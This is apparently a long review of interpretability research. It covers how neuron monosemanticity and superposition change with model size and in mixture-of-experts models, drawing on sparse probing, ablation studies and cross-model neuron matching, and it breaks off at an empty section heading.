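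*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared toy autoencoders of the same total size, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues. One was a dense network with 20 hidden dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension and so had less superposition. The dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, but the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. The experts avoided some interference by representing fewer features. As with the earlier autoencoders, this result is about directions rather than single neurons.

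Yang and colleagues studied single neurons in small transformers trained on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is always known. In wider MLPs, the best neurons matched board properties more closely. Making fewer neurons active at a time usually helped too, but the sparsest settings were not always the best. The wider models also had more weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of neurons. Yang and colleagues also warn that neurons in ordinary experts can remain polysemantic, because each expert is itself a dense MLP.

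*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports the most positive results for ordinary language models. It tested how well groups of 1 to 64 neurons could identify each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, in 12 models. The best single neurons in mixture-of-experts models consistently did better than those in dense models, and the gap narrowed when the test used more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar total parameter count that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

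The test may favour models with many experts. Herbst and colleagues used the best expert from any layer for each concept, so these models had more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If a neuron can respond to both closing brackets and birds, it will look monosemantic as long as its expert never receives text about birds. Keeping the two separate still helps the model, but the separation comes from the router. The models also differed in other ways, so the trend across them can't be attributed to the number of experts alone.

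Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, ran a more controlled comparison and found the opposite for a layer's outputs. They trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal computation per token. The standard mixture-of-experts model had 768 small experts per layer and ran 38 of them for each token. In a modified version, each expert could write to only one of the 768 output dimensions.

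The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe what each output dimension responded to, then testing the description on new text. The score is higher when a description fits its own dimension better than it fits others.

| Design | Total parameters | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
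| One output dimension per expert | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard design predicted text best but had the least readable outputs. Its selected experts all write to the same dimensions, so each dimension mixes their contributions. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' findings, because neurons inside the experts can become more specialized while their combined output becomes harder to interpret. Mankash and colleagues scored the outputs of only one trained model per design, so they could not tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

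### Mixed experts with specialized neurons

Researchers disagree about whether whole experts specialize. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that experts usually handle several unrelated things. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert covered a single subject, its features should all fall in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's features fell in 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

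*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) identifies a "standing committee" of experts that the router favours in nearly every subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which need not match human categories. Experts without clear subjects can still differ from one another. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) compared the main features of all 128 experts in one layer of a Qwen3 model. On average, two experts in the same broad domain shared about 0.5% of their combined features, and two in different domains shared about 0.1%.

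Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that made the largest contributions on text from each of several domains, including code, mathematics and medicine. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%. Neurons important for only one domain tended to be concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons important for other domains. An expert can therefore look mixed even if many of its neurons are specialized.

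Routing affects this ranking because a neuron contributes more to medical text when the router sends its expert more medical tokens. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis after adjusting for how often each expert ran, and neurons still overlapped more within domains than between them. All six models are mixtures of experts, so the study cannot show whether neurons in a dense model of the same width would be less specialized.

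## Known features traced through language models of seven sizes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 100 known features, such as "this text is French", through seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Tracing features this way shows what happens to each one as a language model grows, which comparisons of whole groups of neurons don't show. The features fall into ten categories, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word phrases such as "social security", and facts about people. The leading models in 2023 were already more than ten times as large as the biggest of these seven, so the results need checking against newer models.

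### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test whether that activity reveals a feature. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows that the information is present but not which neurons carry it. A sparse probe can use at most *k* neurons.

To trace French, Gurnee and colleagues ran passages in nine languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament through each model and averaged each MLP neuron's activity over each passage. In each layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activity differed most between French and other passages. They then trained a probe on these neurons, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, and trained it again on the rest. They repeated this step to reduce the number of neurons, *k*, from 256 to 1. They did the same for the other features and compared the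 models by their best layers.

The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are French) with recall (the share of French passages that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 of 1,000 passages are French and a probe flags 120 passages, 90 of them French, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90%, and its F1 is about 0.82. In a test averaged over models and features, the best single neuron scored about 0.83 and the best eight about 0.9. A randomly chosen neuron scored 0.57, so a middling score is weak evidence that a neuron is related to the feature.

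### Why a rising curve has several explanations

If the score stays high down to *k* = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the feature. If the score is poor with one neuron and good with many, the information is spread out. In an extreme case, probes for whether a factual statement is false kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even these probes were detecting a general response to unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

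Superposition and a union of narrower features can produce the same curve. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of athletes from five sports, and a layer has one neuron for each sport. The best single neuron finds a fifth of the athletes with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33, while all five neurons together find every athlete. A group of polysemantic neurons could produce the same jump if each responded to athletes and many other things, and only their sum identified athletes reliably.

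Researchers can sometimes distinguish a union from superposition by checking which neurons are active together. Each athlete activates one neuron in a union but several in superposition. This check fails for combined features. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. All three would be active together, and a probe would do badly with one neuron and well with three, even without superposition.

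Sparse probes can also miss copies of a feature. If ten neurons carry the same signal, a probe needs only one of them, and the other nine add nothing to its score. A feature that a probe can detect from one neuron may therefore be present in many others.

### Which features changed with size

On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, so a probe needed fewer neurons to detect them. The average combines several different patterns.

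| Change in larger models | Examples | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron now detects the feature | facts about people, some kinds of context | larger models learn rarer features |
| Single neurons detect the feature less well | some simple properties of the text | a broad feature splits into narrower ones |
| Little change | parts of speech, two-word phrases | small models already represent the feature |

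The reason in the first row comes from the quantization model, in which larger networks also learn skills that are less useful. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate neuron splitting with words in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of them, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. No single neuron would then detect capitals in general, so the representation would look less sparse even though the neurons had become more specialized.

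This account of capitals is a hypothesis. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues suggest predicting the activity of the broad neuron in one model from the sum of a few narrow neurons in another. Some other features gained or lost a single neuron that represented them well, with no clear pattern.

Part of the average trend may come from searching more neurons. The largest model has about 43 times as many as the smallest, so its best match for a feature could be closer by chance. Measuring typical neurons gives the opposite result. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) picked 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and measured how far each neuron's activity departed from its average on the feature that affected it most. These departures became less distinctive as the models grew, which they interpret as a decline in monosemanticity.

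Both results can be correct if, as Dravid and colleagues found, the neurons that recur across models become more selective while the other neurons, a growing group, stay less selective. Wang and colleagues also used fixed lists of features, such as nine programming languages. On such a list, a neuron that responds only to error messages in Python would score lower than one that responds to all Python code, even though it is more specialized. Splitting a feature into narrower ones could therefore look like a loss of monosemanticity.

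### Phrases in early layers, contexts in middle layers

The clearest evidence of superposition came from 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words. Gurnee and colleagues found many early-layer neurons that almost perfectly distinguished one of these phrases from other word pairs that shared one of its words. But on more varied text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of a longer phrase.

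Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. In one layer, three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many other things, which differed from neuron to neuron. Adding their activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the test. Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one can end at any given token. They therefore never occur together, which is the condition that let features share units with little interference in the toy autoencoders.

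Large input weights and negative biases, which suppress false readings in the toy models, occurred together mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This is further evidence of superposition, though Gurnee and colleagues note that the pattern might have another cause.

Neurons in early layers may nevertheless become more selective as models grow. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted how many different tokens accounted for at least 95% of the times a neuron was active. In the lower half of the network, this number was smaller in larger models. A neuron that responds to five unrelated tokens instead of 50 is more selective, but it is still polysemantic.

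Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons in the middle layers. These neurons respond to a property of a whole passage, such as being in French or being a patent document. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Such neurons may help a model interpret words whose meaning depends on context. A context feature stays active alongside many other features, so sharing a neuron with them would cause frequent interference.

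It is difficult to prove that a context neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many code neurons turn off inside comments. A neuron might respond to a rare feature absent from the test data. The parliamentary passages are similar in style and subject, so a probe could partly rely on something other than language.

### Removing one French neuron

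Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use these neurons by fixing the activity of individual context neurons at zero and measuring the change in loss. Loss increased mostly on text from the neuron's own context. For French, the size of the increase differed greatly between the smallest and largest models.

| Parameters | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Increase in loss on French text |
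|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 | 8% |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 | 0.2% |

The effect was about 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. We would expect this if the best French neuron's relative contribution were inversely proportional to the total number of neurons. Width alone cannot account for the drop, since each layer has only eight times as many neurons. The similarity between the two ratios may be a coincidence, because it is based on two models and rounded percentages.

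Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) repeated the test at 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters in *Learning from Emergence*. Ablating a French neuron again did less damage in larger models and had little effect on other languages. They took this as a hint that larger models are less monosemantic, and proposed that this helps explain why larger models perform better. The ablation does not establish either claim, because a neuron can respond only to French and still contribute little to the model's predictions.

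The selection method adds another uncertainty, because a probe finds neurons that detect French well, which may not be the ones that affect the output most. Gurnee and colleagues ablated individual neurons that detected a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, and found that the model's answers hardly changed. They suggest that these neurons may only respond to a fact the model has already computed, or that other neurons act as backups.

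### Backup, splitting or a smaller role

If other neurons back up the French neuron, ablating all of them together should raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one alone. Suppose 40 French neurons in the largest model each add 0.2% to the loss when ablated alone. If they contribute independently, ablating all 40 should add about 8%. A much larger increase would suggest that they back each other up.

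Experiments on groups of neurons in newer models are suggestive but inconclusive. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) studied neurons for particular kinds of fact, such as where a company has its headquarters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, some answers stayed correct after the removal of 1,000 such neurons but not after the removal of 3,000. Removing only the additional 2,000 affected few of these answers, so most of them failed only when both sets were removed.

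This looks like backup, but independent contributions could produce the same result. Suppose the correct answer scores 2.5 points higher than the next-best answer, and the first 1,000 neurons contribute 1 point of that lead while the other 2,000 contribute 2 points. The model would still answer correctly after either set is removed, but not after both are. Measuring the change in the lead, instead of whether the answer is correct, would distinguish the two explanations.

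*Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that a model can keep using a language after losing the neurons identified as specific to it. The experiment gradually turned off these neurons to see which other language the model would fall back on. Setting them to zero was not enough to make the model switch, so the researchers had to use −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. Negative values remove the neurons' signal and also push later layers in the opposite direction. With these neurons at zero, other parts of the model must have carried enough information to continue in the original language.

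Some of that information may lie in neurons that several languages share. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that turning off both shared and language-specific neurons reduced accuracy in a language more than turning off only the language-specific ones. The comparison is imperfect because turning off both kinds also meant turning off more neurons.

Later layers can also provide backup through self-repair, by compensating for damage to an earlier unit. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) applied a method that could detect this to a neuron for German in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The researchers ablated the neuron while holding all later activity at its normal values, which isolates the neuron's direct effect on the output. They then kept the neuron intact but gave the later layers the activity they would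 have had after the ablation. If later layers compensated for most of the damage in large models, the direct effect in those models would be much larger than the total effect. The study covered only the small model, so it does not establish whether this happens in large ones.

Splitting would concentrate the damage in one kind of French, such as legal text, and an average over all French text would hide this. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activity of context neurons on every token, partly to rule out neurons that respond only to French nouns. A complete split is therefore unlikely, but narrower neurons could exist beside a general one and take over part of its function.

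The simplest explanation of the French result is that each neuron plays a smaller role. This requires only that more neurons each help a little with French, without copies or a split. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models could generally keep 99% of their accuracy with a greater share of their activations set to zero. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but it would also happen if many activations were individually unimportant.

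Some neurons remain essential even in large models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched for the neurons whose removal did the most damage and found that masking three of them in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose about sixfold. These neurons were essential to the model's general ability to produce language, but they have no clear connection to a specific feature such as French.

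### Tracing features in newer models

Many researchers now trace features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction counts as a feature, even if it involves many neurons.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) looked for features specific to one of 15 languages. It found 540 among about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. The distribution across layers was similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Features shared by most of the languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at that language and affected the others relatively little.

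The number of such features is a poor indicator of model size because it depends on the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation can split into features for question marks, periods and commas. A larger dictionary makes such distortions more likely even if the language model stays the same. Researchers therefore need to hold the dictionary size fixed when they compare models.

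*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each autoencoder learned a coefficient for how strongly each feature's activity persists from token to token. The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in the smallest model to 0.338 in the largest. This could mean that larger models use more of their features for context, but the paper does not test this explanation.

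Other studies find continuity across sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined how features respond to changes in language, script and wording in Gemma 3 models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the main pattern held at all three sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learned simple maps between the internal vectors of different-sized models in the same family. These maps let researchers transfer autoencoders between models and, in some cases, transfer probes without retraining them. A feature can therefore persist as a direction even if the neurons that carry it change.

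How closely the features match depends on the measure. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) paired autoencoder features from Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Overall similarity between the paired sets peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers and was about 0.35 in the early ones. But the activity of the two features in a pair was most strongly correlated when both came from early layers or both from late layers.

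Larger models may also share more features across languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that the features indicating toxic text in different languages overlapped somewhat more in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, especially for related languages. If the same applies to other features, a larger model could rely less on neurons dedicated to a single language, such as French, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

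Researchers still use sparse probing to study single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate an MLP's output from its input. The neurons did at least as well as the transcoder features in all eight comparisons.

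Two-word phrases were again the exception. On 1,500 phrases, the neurons' average score was 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the transcoder features. The neurons could separate the test examples without being dedicated to the phrases, as in Gurnee and colleagues' early layers. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neurons' top-activating text contained the target phrase in 20.1% of cases.

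Probing one layer at a time can also miss that a function is spread across several layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies small groups of neurons that together carry out a function. The group for adding a plural "-s" has nine neurons in seven layers. The group for choosing between "there is" and "there are" also has nine, each in a different layer, so a sparse probe of one layer could find at most one of them.

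## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

Sparse probing finds neurons only for features that researchers have thought to test. Comparing separately trained networks doesn't require choosing features in advance. If two networks each contain a neuron that responds to the same inputs, the response probably reflects something in the data, because an accident of one training run is unlikely to recur in another. Dravid and colleagues used this idea to track a population of neurons across language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion.

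### Rosetta neurons and universal neurons

The method began with vision models. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared networks that classify images with networks that generate them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images, then correlated the activations of its units with those of units in the other networks, position by position within each image. They kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They typically found around 50 shared concepts, including object outlines, body parts and colours. Several units in one network often expressed the same concept, so they grouped these units into clusters.

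In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring neurons in five versions of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. They measured correlations between neurons in different models over 100 million tokens. For comparison, they correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a real neuron, averaged over the other models, exceeded its best correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5. The table's counts for the first two models are the reported share multiplied by the number of neurons.

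| Model | MLP neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.2% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.3% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.3% | 1,253 |

Results from the two GPT-2 models suggest that larger models have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium, so something other than size must also matter. Gurnee and colleagues left the effect of scale open.

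Most universal neurons were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property or a topic such as medicine.

Universal neurons also had many near-duplicates within the same model, so they can be partly redundant there. For example, 105 responded to the marker that begins a text. Very few had nearly identical weights, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons may share a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or that the model averages their independent errors.

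### Matching neurons from different model families

Dravid and colleagues compared models from different families, which differed in design, in how they split text into tokens, and often in training data. If one model splits "JavaScript" into "Java" and "Script" and another splits it into "Jav" and "aScript", they share no boundary inside the word. The researchers therefore averaged each neuron's activity over all the text between shared boundaries.

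They then ran about 10 million tokens of text through both models and calculated the Pearson correlation between every MLP neuron in one and every MLP neuron in the other:

correlation = average of (*a* − *μ*ₐ)(*b* − *μ*ᵦ) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*ᵦ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two neurons' activities at the same place in the text, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activity. The correlation is 1 if the activities always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

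Two neurons from different models count as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 in one model have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 with neuron B1 in the other, and B1 is the closest neuron to both. A1 matches B1 because it is also the closest neuron to B1, but A2 has no match, even if it responds to nearly the same thing.

The rule sets no minimum correlation, so it can accept weaker matches than the test for universal neurons. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 neurons (7.2%) matched a neuron in GPT-2 small. Only 1.3% had passed the test for universal neurons, even though that test compared versions of the same model.

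For vision, the researchers matched a diffusion model, which generates images, with a model trained to represent images, using 50,000 generated images for each pair. In a separate check on two non-generative models, generated images produced about 93% as many matches as real ones, and the two sets of matches overlapped by roughly 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### More matches but a smaller share

Each point on a scaling curve comes from two models of similar size, such as OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. Dravid and colleagues fitted the number of matches as

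*R* = *cx*^α

where *x* is the average number of neurons in the two models and *c* is a constant. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. Requiring a neuron to have a match in three families instead of two gave a similar pattern.

The table shows what different exponents imply for the fiftyfold increase in neurons from the smallest language models to the largest.

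| Exponent | Growth in matched neurons | Final share relative to initial share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the number of neurons increases the number of matches by 52%. If 7.2% of the smaller model's neurons have a match, about 5.5% of the larger model's do. The net gain in matches equals only 3.7% of the number of added neurons.

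The fits have R² values around 0.99, so they account for about 99% of the variation on logarithmic scales. But some curves have only three points and none has more than six, and a count that rises steadily will often look close to a power law over so few sizes. The consistency of the exponents across model families is stronger evidence than the R² values.

Larger models have more neurons to match, so the researchers checked whether this alone could produce the trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. The same was true of trained networks when the researchers scrambled the order of one model's activity, so that the correlations compared responses to different inputs. Scrambling left only about 20 to 100 matches. Looser matching rules, which paired neurons if each was among the other's several nearest neighbours, found more pairs but gave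 similar exponents.

The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so extra data cannot explain why the larger ones have more matches. However, the larger models had fewer training tokens per parameter, which might have lowered the share of their neurons that matched if neurons take a long time to develop recurring roles.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much training time matters. In five GPT-2 small models, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Tripling the training time therefore raised the share by only about a fifth, while an exponent of 0.6 implies an almost fivefold decline across the language models. Differences in relative training time are unlikely to explain all of that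 decline, although neurons in large models may settle more slowly.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of training. Matches increased steadily in the DINOv2 family of vision models but not in its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training pushes its internal representations to keep some of their statistics from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons, but they did not test the explanation.

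### An allocation model of neuron capacity

To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues treat clean representation in a single neuron as a limited resource. They assume that a network has *N* neurons and represents more than *N* features, so it must use superposition. They rank the features by how much each helps to reduce the loss, and assume that the importance of the feature with rank *r* is

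*w*ᵣ = *Cr*^(−β), with β above 1

Each feature also has an isolation score *s*ᵣ, measured in the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the variance in that neuron's activity that comes from the feature, divided by the variance that comes from everything else. If the feature accounts for 80% of that neuron's variance, the score is 80/20, or 4.

The network chooses the scores that maximize

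Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where κ is a constant. The logarithm represents diminishing returns. If the network tries to read a feature from its best neuron, the remaining uncertainty, measured as variance, is 1/(1 + *s*ᵣ) of the original. Raising the score from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, but raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it only from 10% to about 9%. The budget grows in proportion to *N* because the model assumes that the average variance per neuron has a fixed limit and that every neuron has some unavoidable noise.

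At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. If it were not, the network could improve by moving some of the budget from one feature to another. The value of a little more isolation is the derivative of *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), so for some constant λ,

*w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ) = λ

Let *r*₀ be the rank at which the score reaches zero. At that rank, λ equals *Cr*₀^(−β), and substituting this into the equation gives

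*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features ranked above the cutoff, and zero for the rest. When *r*₀ is large, these scores add up to an amount roughly proportional to *r*₀^β, because the sum of *r*^(−β) approaches a fixed limit when β is above 1. The total must equal κ*N*, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β).

A feature produces a match when its score is at least some threshold τ. Features up to rank *r*₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β) meet this threshold, so the number of matches also grows as *N*^(1/β). The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2 down to about 1.4.

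For example, let β be 2, κ be 1 and the threshold be 3. The table gives the best isolation scores for networks with 100 and 10,000 neurons.

| Feature's rank | Score with 100 neurons | Score with 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 6,170 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 385 |
| 10 | 0 | 61 |
| 39 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The small network has four features above the threshold and the large one has 39. The number of matches grows about tenfold while the number of neurons grows a hundredfold, so the matched share falls from 4% to 0.4%. The average score of the matched features rises from 24 to 255. The budget left for each remaining neuron falls from about 0.035 in the small network to 0.004 in the large one.

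Dravid and colleagues call this predicted separation the Neuron Polarization Effect. As the network grows, the neurons for the most important features should become cleaner, while the remaining neurons carry increasingly mixed signals. Even when the score is zero, the network can still represent a feature by spreading it thinly over many neurons.

Isolation also determines how well neurons match across models. If a feature has the same score *s* in two models and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the two neurons have a correlation of *s*/(1 + *s*). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9.

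The researchers simulated pairs of networks with the predicted scores and matched their neurons by the same rule. The number of matches grew at the predicted rate for values of β from 1.5 to 3. This confirms that the matching method can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces the predicted scores, because the researchers built them into the simulation.

The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured β independently. Any β above 1 makes the matched share fall, so the decline follows almost directly from the assumption about importance. A stronger test would estimate feature importance from the data and use it to predict the exponent. Dravid and colleagues say the effect has yet to be derived from how networks learn.

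### Are the matched neurons more selective?

Dravid and colleagues measured the selectivity of neurons in language models by comparing each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that represents each token in the model's output. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of each neuron's similarities, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens differ greatly from the rest. A neuron that had the same effect on one in every 1,000 tokens and no effect on the others would have an excess kurtosis of about 995, compared with about 5 if it affected one in ten.

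In Pythia, the average for matched neurons increased with model size, while the average for unmatched neurons decreased and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same general pattern.

This measure covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in the middle of the network might respond only to French and still score near zero because it influences predictions through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with high output kurtosis become common only after about the halfway point of GPT-2 medium. A low average for unmatched neurons is therefore weak evidence that they are polysemantic.

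For vision models, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that a single visual feature explained all 20 images that activated it most. GPT-5.4 received those images with maps of where the activity occurred. At each size of OpenCLIP, a family of vision models, it judged five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones. As model size increased, the proportion judged monosemantic rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models gave similar results.

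As a check, the judge predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could therefore identify much of what the neurons respond to, but it made enough errors that the exact percentages should not be given much weight. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons was similar whether the judge was given two images or 50.

A third measure, which works for both kinds of model, is the excess kurtosis of a neuron's activity before the nonlinear function. It is high if the neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active. In Pythia and OpenCLIP, excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for the rest.

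None of these measures defines monosemanticity. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit responding to both cats and dogs might count as monosemantic if the feature is "mammals" but not if the feature is a single species. They say their results should be read as relative trends between populations. In the abstract on their project page, they describe matched neurons as "increasingly monosemantic" with scale, but in the paper's abstract they say only that the neurons' greater selectivity is consistent with this.

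### A shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models give clean neurons to less important features, more of those neurons should respond to specialized material. Dravid and colleagues tested this by collecting the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron in Pythia. They sorted the passages into five kinds of text and divided each kind's share of the passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so if 24% of the passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

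The ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no such shift, and the results for Qwen2.5 were similar. Every Pythia model had the same training data, so the increase for code did not come from larger models training on more of it.

However, the categories are broad. "Mathematics" contains only one dataset, and scientific papers full of equations belong to another category. A neuron that responds to the layout of the mathematics questions would count as mathematical. A neuron whose top passages are all code might be detecting a bracket that also appears in other kinds of text.

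Larger models can have more neurons for prose even when prose makes up a smaller share of their matched neurons. If the number of matched neurons grows tenfold while the share for prose falls by half, the number for prose still grows fivefold.

The researchers then examined one specialized neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model more closely. It had a match in OPT, and its top passages were related to JavaScript. For comparison, they used the same rule to choose an unmatched neuron from the same layer. They chose both neurons using ordinary training text before testing them on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages.

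The test was to pick out the JavaScript functions, which contain about 6% of the collection's tokens. For each neuron, the researchers ranked all functions by the neuron's average activity and selected from the top until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the true JavaScript set. They then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code (lower is better).

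| Selection | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript set | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron identified JavaScript almost perfectly, and training on the functions it selected worked about as well as training on the true set. The unmatched neuron also responded to PHP and other web code, which may explain why the functions it selected were more useful than random ones despite containing little more JavaScript.

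Asking the whole Pythia model to name the programming language also gave an F1 of 0.98. Reading the neuron was about twice as fast because the neuron sits halfway through the network, so the later layers did not have to run. DSIR, which selects text by comparing short sequences of words with examples of the target, reached 0.83.

This is strong evidence that one neuron is dedicated to JavaScript, but much weaker evidence about matched neurons in general. The researchers picked each neuron for how strongly it activated on its top passages, not for how well it worked as a detector, so another unmatched neuron might have done much better. A comparison across many languages, using the best detector from each population, would be fairer.

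### Removing the matched population

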